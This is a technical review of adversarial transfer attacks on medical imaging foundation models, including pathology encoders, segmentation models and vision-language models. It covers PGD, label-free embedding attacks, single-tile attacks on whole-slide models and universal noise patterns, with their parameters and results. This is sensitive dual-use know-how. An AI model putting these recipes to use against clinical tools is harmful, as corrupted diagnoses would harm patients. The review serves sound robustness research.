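# Transfer Attacks on Medical Foundation Models and Medical Vision-Language Models

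## Medical foundation models and how attacks transfer between models

A medical foundation model is a large neural network pretrained once on a broad collection of medical data and then reused for many clinical tasks, such as typing a tumour, outlining an organ, finding similar past cases or drafting a report. In a transfer attack, the attacker uses one model, the surrogate, to compute a small change to an image, then submits the changed image to another model, the target, whose internals the attacker cannot inspect. Researchers had shown before 2023 that such changes carry over between medical classifiers built for a single task. Foundation models change the setting because hospitals, companies and researchers can now build many tools on the same downloadable weights.

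Whether sharing weights widely makes medical AI easier to attack depends on three separate quantities. Exposure is the number of tools that depend on the same weights. Transfer is how well a change computed on one model works on another. Fragility is how much damage a change of a given size does to a given model. Wide sharing raises exposure almost by definition, but it does not necessarily raise transfer or fragility.

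### Four families of medical model

Pathology encoders turn scans of stained tissue into lists of numbers called embeddings. A scanned slide is a gigapixel image, so software first cuts it into small tiles, which the encoder processes one by one. Developers pretrain these encoders by self-supervision, which needs no diagnoses. In *Virchow2*, Zimmermann, Vorontsov and colleagues (2024) explain that training creates randomly altered views of each tile, for instance by cropping and recolouring it, and adjusts the network to bring their embeddings close together. A further term in the objective keeps the embeddings of different tiles spread out. The Virchow2 encoder was trained on 3.1 million slides. UNI2-h was trained on over 200 million tiles and returns 1,536 numbers for each tile, according to Mahmood Lab's *Model Card for UNI*. To build a clinical tool, a developer can freeze the encoder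 and train only a head, a small classifier that predicts, for example, tissue type from the embedding. For a whole slide, the head pools the embeddings of many tiles. The same frozen encoder can be used for diagnosis, tumour subtyping and survival prediction, with a separate head for each.

Both encoders are easy to obtain. Virchow2's weights are on a public website, and Mahmood Lab releases UNI2-h for non-commercial academic research to people who register with an institutional email address. *DaX* (2026) lists UNI2 and Virchow2 among ten pathology encoders pretrained with DINOv2, a self-supervised method that became popular on ordinary photographs. The slides used to train these encoders differ far more than the training method does.

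With a promptable segmentation model, the user marks a target with a box or a click, and the model returns a mask, the set of pixels that belong to the target. The design comes from Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), which was made for ordinary photographs and has an image encoder, a small encoder for the user's prompt and a decoder that combines the two into a mask. Ma, He and colleagues (2024), in *Segment anything in medical images*, made MedSAM by starting from SAM's weights and retraining the image encoder and the decoder on medical images with expert masks, drawn from a collection of 1.57 million image-mask pairs. With it, a radiologist can box a tumour on the slices of a CT scan and compute its volume from the resulting masks. SAM-Med3D keeps SAM's general design but none of its weights. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *SAM-Med3D*, trained it from scratch as a fully three-dimensional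 network, on a dataset of 22,000 scans and 143,000 masks, so that a single click can segment a structure through a whole volume.

Image-text encoders place pictures and sentences in one shared space of embeddings. They follow CLIP, an OpenAI model. Training takes images with their captions and raises the cosine similarity of true pairs (the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way) while lowering that of mismatched pairs. For BiomedCLIP, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *BiomedCLIP*, collected 15 million figures and captions from 4.4 million scientific articles. PLIP, a pathology counterpart, learned from 208,414 images with descriptions, which its developers gathered from medical Twitter and other public sources, as *Foundation Models in Cancer Pathology* records. Such a model can classify images without further training. Khan, Nawaz and colleagues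 (2026), in *BAPLe++*, set out the usual rule: write one sentence tᵢ for each class, such as "A histopathology image of" followed by the class name, and choose the class whose sentence lies closest to the image,

$$\hat y=\arg\max_i\ \cos\big(f_I(x),\,f_T(t_i)\big),$$

where f_I and f_T are the image and text encoders. The same similarity can rank stored reports or images for a search, and a developer can also train an ordinary head on the image embedding.

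Models that write text join a vision encoder to a large language model. The review *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* describes one example, the pathology assistant PathChat. Its developers connected UNI, the predecessor of UNI2-h, to the language model Llama 2 through a projector, which converts image embeddings into the form in which the language model receives words. They first trained the encoder and projector on 1.18 million image-caption pairs with the language model frozen, then trained the whole system on instructions and questions. LLaVA-Med follows a similar plan, and Zhang and colleagues report results for a version with BiomedCLIP as its vision encoder. MedGemma is Google's open medical model of this type. A clinical tool built on one of these models may need only a written prompt instead of a new head. In *MedFM-Robust*, Cui,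 Huang and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-Med and MedGemma on answering questions about scans, on captioning, and on grounding, which means drawing a box around the structure that a question names. They had to fine-tune the models before testing them on grounding.

### Perturbations, the budget ε and projected gradient descent

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ that an attacker makes to an image x to cause a model to err. The attacker keeps δ within a budget ε, the largest change allowed to any single pixel value, which papers usually write as a fraction of the 255 steps of an 8-bit image. With ε = 8/255, a grey pixel of value 120 can change to any value from 112 to 128, and one of value 3 to any value from 0 to 11, since values can't fall below zero. In a colour image, the limit applies separately to the red, green and blue values of each pixel. A tile of 224 by 224 pixels therefore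 gives the attacker 150,528 values to adjust, each by at most about 3 per cent of the full range at this ε.

On a CT scan, the same budget corresponds to a change in measured density, and the size of that change depends on how software prepared the image. CT scanners measure density in Hounsfield units, with water at 0 and air at about −1,000, and software maps a chosen window of these values onto the range from 0 to 255. Ma and colleagues use a window 400 units wide for soft tissue, 1,500 for lung and 80 for brain. A change of 8/255 is therefore about 12.5 Hounsfield units in soft tissue, 47 in lung and 2.5 in brain. Two CT studies with the same ε can thus allow quite different changes to the underlying scan.

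The standard way to find a perturbation is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker picks a loss L that grows as the model's output gets worse, computes how L responds to each pixel value, and repeats the update

$$\delta_{n+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta_n+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(x+\delta_n)\big)\Big),$$

where α is the step size. Take the pixel of value 120 again, with α = 2/255. If raising the pixel keeps increasing the loss, its value goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The next step would bring it to 130, and the clip returns it to 128. If the gradient changes sign along the way, the pixel turns back. An attacker who wants to lower a loss subtracts the step instead of adding it. Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, whose attack targets models that write text, use this version with ε = 16/255, α = 1/255 and 300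 steps.

The update uses only the sign of the gradient because the budget limits each pixel value separately. To a first approximation, a small δ changes the loss by the sum of δᵢgᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient at pixel value i. This sum is largest when every δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, and it then equals ε times the sum of all the |gᵢ|. Each pixel value changes the loss very little, but all 150,528 of them change it in the same direction. The signs in random noise are unrelated to the gradient's, so most of its contributions cancel.

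### Three kinds of transfer

PGD uses gradients, which can only be computed with the model's weights. An attacker who has all of the target's weights can run PGD on it directly. This is the white-box case, and it involves no transfer. There are three kinds of transfer, and in each the attacker knows less about the target than in the one before.

The mildest form of transfer is shared-encoder transfer, a grey-box attack in which the attacker has the target's encoder but not its head. For example, a laboratory might train a private tumour classifier on the public UNI2-h weights. An attacker could then download UNI2-h and compute noise that disturbs its embeddings, without knowing what clinical task the laboratory's head was trained for.

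Cross-model transfer is a black-box attack in which the attacker has no access to the target model's internals and develops the attack on a different medical model, the surrogate. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, computed a noise pattern on UNI2-h and applied it unchanged to six other pathology encoders. Such an attack can work only through something the surrogate and target share. Wang, Yang and colleagues suggest that separately trained encoders have converged on similar ways of representing tissue, but their main evidence for this is the attack's success. All seven encoders were vision transformers, which split an image into small patches, and most were trained with the DINOv2 recipe, so a shared architecture or training method could also explain the result.

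In general-to-medical transfer, the attacker uses no medical surrogate. Ghosh and colleagues optimised their noise on four general-purpose versions of CLIP, then tested the resulting images on two specialised medical models and on general models such as GPT-5. Their attacker may send the target a few queries or none. The researchers also used MedSAM, a medical model, to find the diagnostically important region and kept the noise out of it.

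Real systems often fall between these cases. MedSAM started from SAM's weights, so noise computed on SAM targets a closely related model, whereas SAM-Med3D shares no weights with SAM. PathChat's developers continued training UNI as part of their assistant, so an attacker with the public UNI weights has an earlier version of PathChat's encoder, not an exact copy. Results for a frozen encoder cannot be assumed to apply to one that a developer has fine-tuned.

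### Why an attack on an embedding needs no labels

To attack a classifier in the ordinary way, the attacker raises the loss on the correct answer. That takes a correct answer, which in medicine usually means an expert's label, and it takes the head that produces the prediction. An attack on the encoder can use the image's own clean embedding as the reference instead. For a single image, the objective that Wang, Yang and colleagues use for their noise pattern comes down to

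$$\min_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\ \cos\big(f(x),\,f(x+\delta)\big),$$

where f is the frozen encoder. Both embeddings come from f, so an unlabelled image and the public weights are enough. One practical detail follows from the formula: the computation has to start from a little random noise, because at δ = 0 the similarity is already at its maximum of 1 and the gradient there is zero. A targeted variant pulls the embedding towards that of an image the attacker has chosen, and Ghosh and colleagues work this way. It needs no diagnostic label either.

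An attacker who targets the embedding without access to the head has less control over the final prediction. If a linear head computes a score w·f(x) and the attack moves the embedding by Δ, the score changes by w·Δ. A large movement perpendicular to w leaves the score unchanged, while a small one along w can change the diagnosis. Disturbing the embedding therefore makes errors likely across many heads, but it does not guarantee an error in any particular head, and the attacker has no direct way to choose the wrong answer. For the same reason, measuring the drop in similarity between embeddings cannot replace testing the attack on clinical tasks.

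### Measures and controls

For classification and for questions with fixed answers, papers usually report the accuracy drop, which is clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack, in percentage points. Some divide this by clean accuracy to give a relative drop, which can look much larger. In the benchmark by Cui and colleagues, which applies ordinary image corruptions and no attacks, Gemini-2.5-flash fell by 36.1 points from a clean accuracy of 67.0 per cent, a relative drop of 54 per cent. Interpreting a drop also requires knowing the accuracy of blind guessing, which is 11 per cent on a test with nine equally common tissue types.

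Segmentation studies measure overlap. If G is the expert's mask and S the model's, the Dice coefficient is

$$\mathrm{Dice}(G,S)=\frac{2\,|G\cap S|}{|G|+|S|}.$$

Two masks of 100 pixels each that share 80 pixels have a Dice score of 0.8. Identical masks score 1, and masks with no overlap score 0. An attack's damage is the drop in Dice from the clean image to the attacked one. Some papers instead report intersection over union, which is the shared area divided by the combined area. The same two masks score 80/120, or 0.67, on that measure, so the two kinds of score can't be compared directly.

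Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that meet a study's criterion for failure, which varies widely between studies. In one experiment on 100 chest X-rays, Ghosh and colleagues count any attack that induces an incorrect class. A targeted study would count only attacks that produce the wrong class the attacker wanted, which is much harder to achieve. The rate also depends on whether the study includes images that the model already misclassifies. If a model errs on 30 per cent of clean images and the study counts every wrong answer after the attack, it could report a 30 per cent success rate for noise that has no effect.

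Free-text answers have no single correct wording, so some studies use a second language model as a judge. Ghosh and colleagues give GPT-4 the target model's answers for the clean and attacked images and ask it to score how much the clinical findings differ. They instruct it to reward a plausible but different diagnosis and to heavily penalise a change in the type of scan, such as an X-ray described as an MRI. Because the score measures distance from the model's earlier answer rather than from the truth, an attack that happened to correct a mistaken report could score well. As a small but useful check on the judge, they also had three medical interns, under a senior expert, rate 30 attacked cases per imaging type.

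All of these measures need a clean baseline from the same model, task and images without the perturbation. For models that write text, the baseline should include repeated runs on the unchanged image, because a model that samples its words can give different reports on the same scan.

A study also needs a control with random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation, to separate the effect of the attacker's optimisation from that of slightly degrading the image. Medical tasks can be fragile even to noise that nobody optimised. Cui and colleagues found that ordinary Gaussian noise cut accuracy on fine-tuned grounding by 32.6 points. They set their noise levels by how visibly the image degraded, not by ε, so the figure does not show how much harm random noise of 8/255 would do.

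As a control for their pathology attack, Wang, Yang and colleagues added random noise drawn uniformly between −20 and +20 steps, the same limits as their optimised pattern. Accuracy hardly changed on any encoder. The comparison slightly favours the attack, because uniform noise in that range has a root mean square of about 11.5 steps, while many values in the optimised pattern were at the full ±20. A stricter control would randomly add either +20 or −20 steps to each pixel value.

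## Attacks on a shared encoder when the clinical task is unknown

When a hospital builds a tumour classifier on a public encoder, anyone can download most of the system's weights. The encoder has hundreds of millions, while the hospital's private head may be a single layer with a few thousand. An attacker who has the encoder but not the head can still perturb an image to move its embedding as far from the clean one as the budget ε allows. Wang and colleagues measure that distance by cosine similarity, while other studies use mean squared difference or Euclidean distance.

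### When a shift in the embedding changes an answer

For a linear head, shifting the embedding z by Δ changes the score s = w·z + b by w·Δ. If a positive score means "tumour", the answer changes only when w·Δ has the opposite sign to s and a larger magnitude.

In an invented example, three hospitals use the same encoder with different heads, all with b = 0. An attack adds Δ = (−1.3, 0.1) to the embedding z = (0.9, 0.4), which gives (−0.4, 0.5).

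| Head w | Clean score | w·Δ | Attacked score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.90 | −1.30 | −0.40 | changes |
| (0.7, 0.2) | 0.71 | −0.89 | −0.18 | changes |
| (0, 1) | 0.40 | +0.10 | 0.50 | stays the same |

A large shift in a shared encoder's embedding can break many tasks without breaking all of them. Here the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked embeddings is −0.25, and two of the three tools fail, but the third gives the right answer with a higher score than before.

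Real embeddings have many more dimensions, so the direction of the shift matters more. UNI2-h represents each tile with 1,536 numbers. With that many dimensions, a Δ in a random direction relative to w would typically move the score by only about 1/39 (roughly 1/√1,536) of the maximum for a shift of that length. An embedding attack that breaks many heads at once is therefore probably moving the embedding along directions that those heads use.

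At the other extreme, an attack that exactly reversed the embedding, from z to −z, would reach the cosine objective's minimum and flip the decision of every linear head with b = 0. In practice, embeddings often cluster far from the origin, so even unrelated images have a high cosine similarity. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues) therefore subtracts the average embedding μ of a set of training images before computing the cosine. A head's score, w·z + b, equals w·(z − μ) + (w·μ + b). If the average embedding lies near the head's decision boundary, the second term is close to zero, and reversing the embedding around μ flips that head's decision too.

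A head with several classes predicts the class with the highest score. Class b's score passes class a's when (w_b − w_a)·Δ exceeds the original gap between them, so each additional class is another that could outscore the correct one.

Two complications weaken the attack in real systems. First, fine-tuning the encoder moves the boundaries between classes, and *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) points out that an image that has only just left its class can then fall back into it. An attacker therefore has reason to push the embedding as far as possible instead of stopping at the first error. Second, some tools read only certain layers of the encoder or pass its output through further networks. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024), which covers attacks built on open CLIP encoders, warns that some distortions may therefore never reach the layer that makes the decision.

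The targeted variant, which imitates the embedding of a chosen image, gives the attacker some control over the wrong answer, because every head must treat two images with the same embedding alike. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to produce such perturbations for ten small encoders of ordinary photographs. On average, the downstream classifier put attacked pictures in the same class as the chosen image 97.7 per cent of the time when the attacker's own pictures came from the same animal dataset as the downstream task. The average fell to 60.8 per cent when the attacker had only a different dataset, with a range of 21 to 98 per cent across encoders. The study gives no comparable figures for medical images.

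### One altered tile in a whole slide

Single pathology tiles are a fairly easy target, and the benchmark *THUNDER* (2025) includes PGD at several perturbation budgets in its tests of tile encoders. A whole-slide diagnosis depends on thousands of tiles, and altering all of them would be slow. In *The Butterfly Effect in Pathology*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025) asked how much damage an attacker could do by altering a single tile.

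The researchers attacked three whole-slide models, CHIEF, PRISM and TITAN. Each has a tile encoder and an aggregator, a second pretrained network that combines the tile embeddings into one slide embedding. The attacker has the weights of both but knows nothing about the head trained for the clinical task. For each slide, the researchers picked a tile at random and altered it to maximise the mean squared difference between the clean and attacked slide embeddings. One tile was about 0.1 per cent of a slide, and the stated perturbation budget was 4/255. They trained small neural networks as heads for six tasks on five datasets, attacked 300 slides per task, and evaluated each slide with a head that had not been trained on it. They repeated the single-tile attack four times with new random tiles and averaged the results.

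One tile in thousands can matter because of the way aggregators work. If the aggregator simply averaged N tile embeddings, changing one of them by Δ would move the slide embedding by Δ/N, which is negligible when N is 7,000. Many aggregators instead use attention, in which each tile receives a score sᵢ and the slide embedding is a weighted sum:

$$z=\sum_i a_i f_i,\qquad a_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} .$$

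A perturbation can now change a tile's weight as well as its embedding. Suppose 7,000 tiles have equal scores, and so equal weights of 1/7,000. Raising one tile's score by 8.85, the natural logarithm of 7,000, lifts its weight to about half of the total. The attack computes gradients through both the aggregator and the encoder, so it can find such changes where they exist. Liu and colleagues did not measure how much each part contributed to the damage, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

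The table gives accuracy before and after their iterative attack, which is essentially PGD.

| Task | CHIEF | PRISM | TITAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oestrogen receptor status, breast cancer | 87.6 → 87.4 | 83.3 → 63.2 | 85.6 → 80.8 |
| Kidney cancer type (3 classes) | 96.4 → 92.8 | 90.0 → 45.9 | 94.5 → 83.7 |
| Lung cancer type (2 classes) | 93.1 → 91.6 | 93.1 → 62.2 | 96.2 → 85.9 |
| Tumour in lymph node | 84.3 → 55.8 | 95.3 → 47.8 | 98.3 → 43.6 |
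| Brain tumour type (12 classes) | 90.6 → 85.8 | 89.9 → 35.3 | 95.9 → 76.3 |
| IDH mutation, brain tumour | 91.1 → 90.0 | 88.6 → 54.5 | 92.0 → 85.2 |

The abstract reports a loss of up to 20 per cent, far below the paper's own results. The largest loss was 61.7 points, for PRISM on brain tumour types under a single-step attack called FGSM. CHIEF lost less than five points on every task except finding tumours in lymph nodes. The same kind of attack can thus ruin one model and barely affect another, and a model's result on one task is a poor guide to its result on the next.

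The number of altered tiles mattered much more than the size of the change to each. TITAN's accuracy on kidney cancer types was 79.7 per cent with one tile altered, 34.0 per cent with eight altered in turn, and 26.8 per cent with eight optimised together. Raising ε on a single tile from 4/255 to 64/255 lowered accuracy only from 81.7 to 76.4 per cent. Neither altering tiles in turn nor altering them together had a consistent advantage in Liu and colleagues' comparison, although they also list this choice as a decisive factor.

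In the lymph-node task, attacks also succeeded more often on healthy slides than on slides with tumour. This fits the task, since one suspicious tile is enough to make a slide positive, while hiding a tumour means outweighing all the tiles that show it. This difference may also explain why TITAN's accuracy fell to around 42 per cent. About 40 per cent of the slides in the dataset contain tumour, so a tool that called every slide positive would score about the same. In a hospital, such attacks would probably cause more false alarms than missed cancers.

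Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models are more fragile. CHIEF, with about 29 million weights, is the most robust of the three models, followed by TITAN with 465 million and PRISM with 1.19 billion. But the models also differ in their training data, training methods and aggregators, so this pattern doesn't establish that size is the cause.

The paper gives a budget of 4/255 for its main results, but for one of the four attack methods, an iterative attack with momentum, the main figures for kidney and lymph-node slides are identical to those the appendix lists under 16/255. The appendix's figures for 4/255 still show large losses on lymph nodes: 20.7 points for CHIEF, 36.5 for PRISM and 47.4 for TITAN.

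The other problem is that FGSM did more damage to PRISM than the 20-step attacks in all six tasks, although more steps should normally find a more damaging perturbation within the same budget. In the paper's formula, the single step starts from the clean tile, where the gradient is zero, as it is for cosine similarity. The code must therefore start from a slightly altered tile or take its signs from rounding errors, and rounding errors would make the perturbation close to random noise. The paper reports no control with random noise of ±4/255 on a single tile. It does report that random noise of up to ±1/255 on every tile undid most of the attack, but that noise is too faint to settle the question.

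Liu and colleagues tested each attack only on the model used to compute it. They never tested tiles altered for PRISM on TITAN or CHIEF. Their results therefore concern the fragility of a shared encoder and aggregator under new heads, not transfer between encoders.

### General-purpose encoders, task by task

Tests on general-purpose encoders cover a wider range of tasks. Pulfer and colleagues ran their centred cosine attack mainly on DINOv2, whose training method many pathology encoders share. They kept the average change small, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, which corresponds to a root mean square change of about 2.5 steps out of 255. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, added a second aim to the embedding distance. Inside a vision transformer, attention weights set how much each image patch draws on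 every other patch, and their attack also makes these weights differ as much as possible from those for the clean image. (As printed, their formula minimises the embedding distance, which would do the opposite of what they describe, so the sign is presumably a slip.)

| Task | Pulfer and colleagues | Silva and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Classification with a trained head | accuracy 96.3% → 2.0% | 98.4% success rate at ε = 2/255 |
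| Classification by CLIP without further training | accuracy 56% → 0.03% | accuracy 0% after attack |
| Segmentation (mean intersection over union) | 81.4 → 13.3 | 42.0 → 0.8 |
| Depth estimation (error, higher is worse) | not tested | 0.49 → 1.46 |
| Retrieval | precision 82.1 → 0.6 on easy queries | right caption not ranked first for 99.8% of images |
| Captioning (CIDEr, similarity to human captions) | 131.4 → 16.4 | 129.1 → 7.2 |
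| Yes/no questions | accuracy 95.9% → 76.0% | not tested |
| Questions other than yes/no and counting | accuracy 76.9% → 41.6% | not tested |

The two columns use different models, datasets and budgets, so they do not show which attack is stronger. Within each column, the damage is broad but uneven. Retrieval collapses because it depends directly on distances between embeddings. Accuracy falls least on yes/no questions, partly because guessing gets about half of them right and because a language model can often guess a likely answer from the question alone.

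Damage also depends on which part of the encoder's output a head uses. A vision transformer produces an embedding for each patch and a separate class token that summarises the image. When Pulfer and colleagues attacked only the class token, classification accuracy fell to 7.9 per cent and the segmentation score to 19.2. Attacking the patch embeddings instead lowered them to 0.1 per cent and 11.6. Similarly, Silva and colleagues found that disturbing the embedding did more harm to classification and retrieval, while disturbing attention did more harm to captioning, segmentation and depth estimation, which depend on where things are in the image. An attacker who does not know the clinical task could therefore disturb both the embedding and attention with little extra computation.

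Attackers lose surprisingly little by not knowing the task. On DINOv2, an attack designed for segmentation reduced the segmentation score to 9.2 but left classification accuracy at 40.6 per cent. The attack on the patch embeddings harmed segmentation almost as much and classification far more. Ordinary image distortions did much less damage than these small, optimised perturbations. Classification accuracy stayed above 94 per cent after heavy blurring or JPEG compression.

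Fine-tuning the whole encoder made attacks much less effective. Pulfer and colleagues computed attacks on three public encoders and tested them on fine-tuned copies. With a frozen DINOv2 encoder, accuracy under attack was 0.2 per cent. It rose to 10.4 per cent with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and to 92.4 per cent with full fine-tuning. The other two encoders followed the same pattern, with 84 to 87 per cent accuracy after full fine-tuning. A hospital that freezes a public encoder, or adapts it lightly, is therefore much more exposed to this attack than one that retrains the whole network. However, an attacker who obtained the retrained weights could compute a new attack on them.

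Attacks transferred weakly to separately trained encoders. Pulfer and colleagues tested 18 encoders and found that attacks sometimes carried over, more often between different sizes of the same model family, but without a clear pattern. Silva and colleagues computed perturbations on one CLIP model and tested them on three others. The perturbations displaced the correct caption from first place for 99.1 per cent of images on the original model, but for only 2.4 to 6.4 per cent on the others. Wang and colleagues' noise pattern did carry over between pathology encoders, which is surprising given these results.

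### Retinal and chest X-ray encoders

Other specialties have widely used public encoders. RETFound was trained on retinal photographs and scans, RAD-DINO on chest X-rays, and CheXzero on chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. No preprint appears to test an embedding attack or any other adversarial attack on these three, although a clinical journal may have published such a test.

The most closely related studies use distortions that were not optimised to fool the encoder. *CRS-Bench* (Lin, Ren et al., 2026) compares 15 encoders, including these three, under blur, compression, noise, reduced contrast and cropping. *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* (2026) reports that RETFound's accuracy fell substantially from 80.6 per cent after broad changes to the colour, contrast and brightness of the retina outside the blood vessels. Some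 of those changes may also have removed real signs of disease. DINOv2's results show that stability under such distortions does not predict stability under attack.

Chest X-ray attacks usually target a finished classifier. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to make altered X-rays that fooled several classifiers. In the single-disease test, clinicians gave the same reading as before for 95.9 per cent of the altered images. However, the method needs the classifier's gradients, so an attacker who has only the encoder could not use it as it stands.

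In *Cracks in Embeddings*, Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026) attacked three frozen chest X-ray encoders, CheXWorld, RadJEPA and X-WIN, and a general encoder, I-JEPA. They trained their own version of X-WIN on a smaller dataset because its weights are not public. One of their attacks, SPSA, tries random changes to the image and tracks which ones move the embedding away from the original. It needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients. They measured AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, which is 0.5 for guessing. At a very large perturbation budget of 0.20 (51/255), SPSA did not change the rounded AUROC of the medical encoders, while I-JEPA's fell from 0.65 to 0.60.

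This is weak evidence that medical encoders are robust. Their clean AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.63, which left little performance for an attack to reduce, and simple contrast changes harmed all three more than SPSA did. SPSA is also a much weaker attack than PGD. In Silva and colleagues' tests on CLIP, SPSA left accuracy at 40 to 44 per cent, while their own gradient attack reduced it to zero. An attacker who has downloaded an encoder can compute its gradients, so they have no reason to use SPSA.

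The training methods give no reason to expect these encoders to resist a gradient attack. RETFound was trained as a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, RAD-DINO uses a method from the DINO family, and CheXzero matches images with text as CLIP does. In Pulfer and colleagues' tests, attacks reduced the accuracy of general-purpose encoders of all three kinds to 6.2 per cent for the masked autoencoder, 0.2 per cent for DINOv2 and 0.03 per cent for CLIP. RETFound, RAD-DINO and CheXzero would probably fail too, but results for ordinary photographs can't show how much accuracy they would lose or which diagnoses would suffer most.

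## One noise pattern against many pathology models

In October 2025, Wang and colleagues reported a noise pattern that carries over from one image to another and from one encoder to another, which they call a universal and transferable adversarial perturbation (UTAP). "Universal" means that the attacker adds the same pattern to every image, whereas Pulfer and colleagues and Silva and colleagues computed a new perturbation for each image. Noise can be universal without transferring to other models, and vice versa. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the work with more datasets, more targets and a first slide-level test.

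### Making the pattern

The researchers took 900 tiles from a public collection of colorectal tissue, 100 from each of nine classes such as fat, mucus, smooth muscle and tumour. The class labels only balance the sample, and the loss does not use them. Each tile measures 224 by 224 pixels, and so does the pattern, which starts at zero everywhere. One update works as follows:

1. Draw five of the 900 tiles.
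2. Divide the pattern into 256 squares of 14 by 14 pixels, keep a random 130 of them and blank the rest.
3. Add the masked pattern to the five tiles, and pass the clean and altered versions through the frozen surrogate, usually UNI2-h.
4. Compute how the cosine similarity between clean and altered embeddings responds to each pixel value of the pattern, treating the encoder's attention weights as constants.
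5. Take one PGD step that lowers the similarity, with ε = 20/255.

The procedure approximately solves

$$\min_{|p_i|\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\ \mathbb{E}_M\,\cos\big(f(x_k),\ f(x_k+M\odot p)\big),$$

where p is the pattern, M is a random mask of zeros and ones, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and N is 900. Ten passes through the tiles make 1,800 updates, which took about 13 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Using 1,800, 2,700 or all 100,000 tiles in the collection brought no significant improvement.

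With B tiles per update and L passes, the step size is

$$\alpha=\frac{\varepsilon\,\theta\,B}{255\,L\,N},$$

which comes to about 0.11 of one step on the 8-bit scale. Since there are LN/B updates, α times their number equals θ times the budget. The setting θ = 10 therefore allows a pixel value to travel ten times the distance from zero to the limit, so it has ample room to turn back when the gradient changes sign. Starting from zero, where the cosine has no gradient, matters little here because 1,799 more updates follow the first.

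### Why a weaker attack on the surrogate transfers better

The random masking and the constant attention weights both come from Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, who worked with ordinary photographs. Inside a transformer, an attention head multiplies its table of attention weights, A, by a table V of the patches' contents. A small change to the image changes the head's output by

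$$d(AV)=A\,dV+(dA)\,V .$$

Attention dropping deletes the second term of the gradient. This slows the attack on the surrogate, because the full gradient lowers similarity there fastest. But the deleted term describes how to redirect this particular encoder's attention, and another encoder may distribute its attention differently, so the damage lost on the surrogate would probably not have transferred.

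Masking discourages effects that depend on many squares of the pattern at once. If an effect depends on two particular squares, both survive the mask in about 26 per cent of updates. If it depends on ten, they all survive in about one update in a thousand, so the optimiser almost never reinforces it. The pattern must therefore work through single squares and small groups. These local effects are more likely to work on a second encoder than an effect that depends on a precise arrangement across the whole tile.

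Wei and colleagues measured the effects of masking and attention dropping separately. They computed perturbations on one vision transformer and counted how often other transformers misclassified the perturbed images. The average success rate was 27.0 per cent with neither method, 34.9 per cent with masking alone and 42.5 per cent with attention dropping alone. It reached 59.2 per cent with both methods and an extra term that rewards larger perturbations.

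The pathology results show the same trade-off. When Wang and colleagues removed both attention dropping and masking, the pattern did more damage to UNI2-h and less to the other encoders. However, transfer was worst when they removed only masking. Taken literally, this means attention dropping alone transferred worse than using neither method, the reverse of what Wei and colleagues' results would predict. Wang and colleagues attribute poor transfer to overfitting on model-specific attention patterns, but this result suggests that masking matters more in pathology.

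The step size, θ, involves a similar compromise. Raising it steadily increased the damage to UNI2-h, but the damage to the other encoders peaked at θ = 10 and then declined. Wang and colleagues used θ = 10 for their main results. An attacker who could not test the targets would not know where that peak lay, so the main results may slightly overstate how well such an attack would transfer.

### Results on the surrogate and on other models

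The researchers trained a linear head for each encoder on embeddings of clean tiles, then added the UNI2-h pattern to 7,180 test tiles from 50 other patients. The table gives accuracy in per cent and adds results for three more models from the 2026 article. CONCH is a pathology encoder trained on captioned images. KimiaNet and CSCO are convolutional networks, an older design that does not divide the image into patches. TCGA is a public cancer archive, and LC25000 is a collection of lung and colon images.

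| Model under attack | Test | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h (the surrogate) | Colorectal tissue, 9 classes | 97.4 | 12.3 |
| Virchow2 | Colorectal tissue, 9 classes | 97.2 | 25.5 |
| Prov-GigaPath | Colorectal tissue, 9 classes | 96.4 | 48.7 |
| CONCH | Tiles, with a trained head | 95.6 | 78.9 |
| CONCH | Tiles, matched to written class names | 79.1 | 69.8 |
| KimiaNet | TCGA tumours, 6 classes | 87.2 | 57.5 |
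| CSCO | TCGA tumours, 6 classes | 51.0 | 11.6 |
| KimiaNet | LC25000 | 92.8 | 46.9 |
| CSCO | LC25000 | 83.1 | 20.0 |

UNI2-h's accuracy fell almost to 11 per cent, the rate expected from random guessing, so its embeddings had become nearly useless to its classification head. Accuracy fell to 24.5 per cent for the first version of Virchow, and the other three encoders, H-optimus-0, H-optimus-1 and H0-mini, also lost substantial accuracy. Random noise had almost no effect, so the damage comes from the pattern's structure.

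Wang and colleagues then used each of the seven encoders in turn as the surrogate, and they report strong transfer in all 42 surrogate-target pairs. They also built patterns on pools of encoders, switching to a randomly chosen member every eight updates. These patterns still degraded encoders in the pool much more than those outside it. Larger pools spread the damage more evenly across outside encoders but weakened the effect on each member, because an update that lowers one member's performance may raise another's.

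The pattern also worked on tissue from other organs. On the six TCGA tumour types, accuracy fell by 16.1 to 51.6 percentage points, depending on the encoder. The preprint had reported a loss of about 20 points for every encoder on what appears to be the same test. On two other collections, the lowest accuracies under attack were about 22 and 14 per cent.
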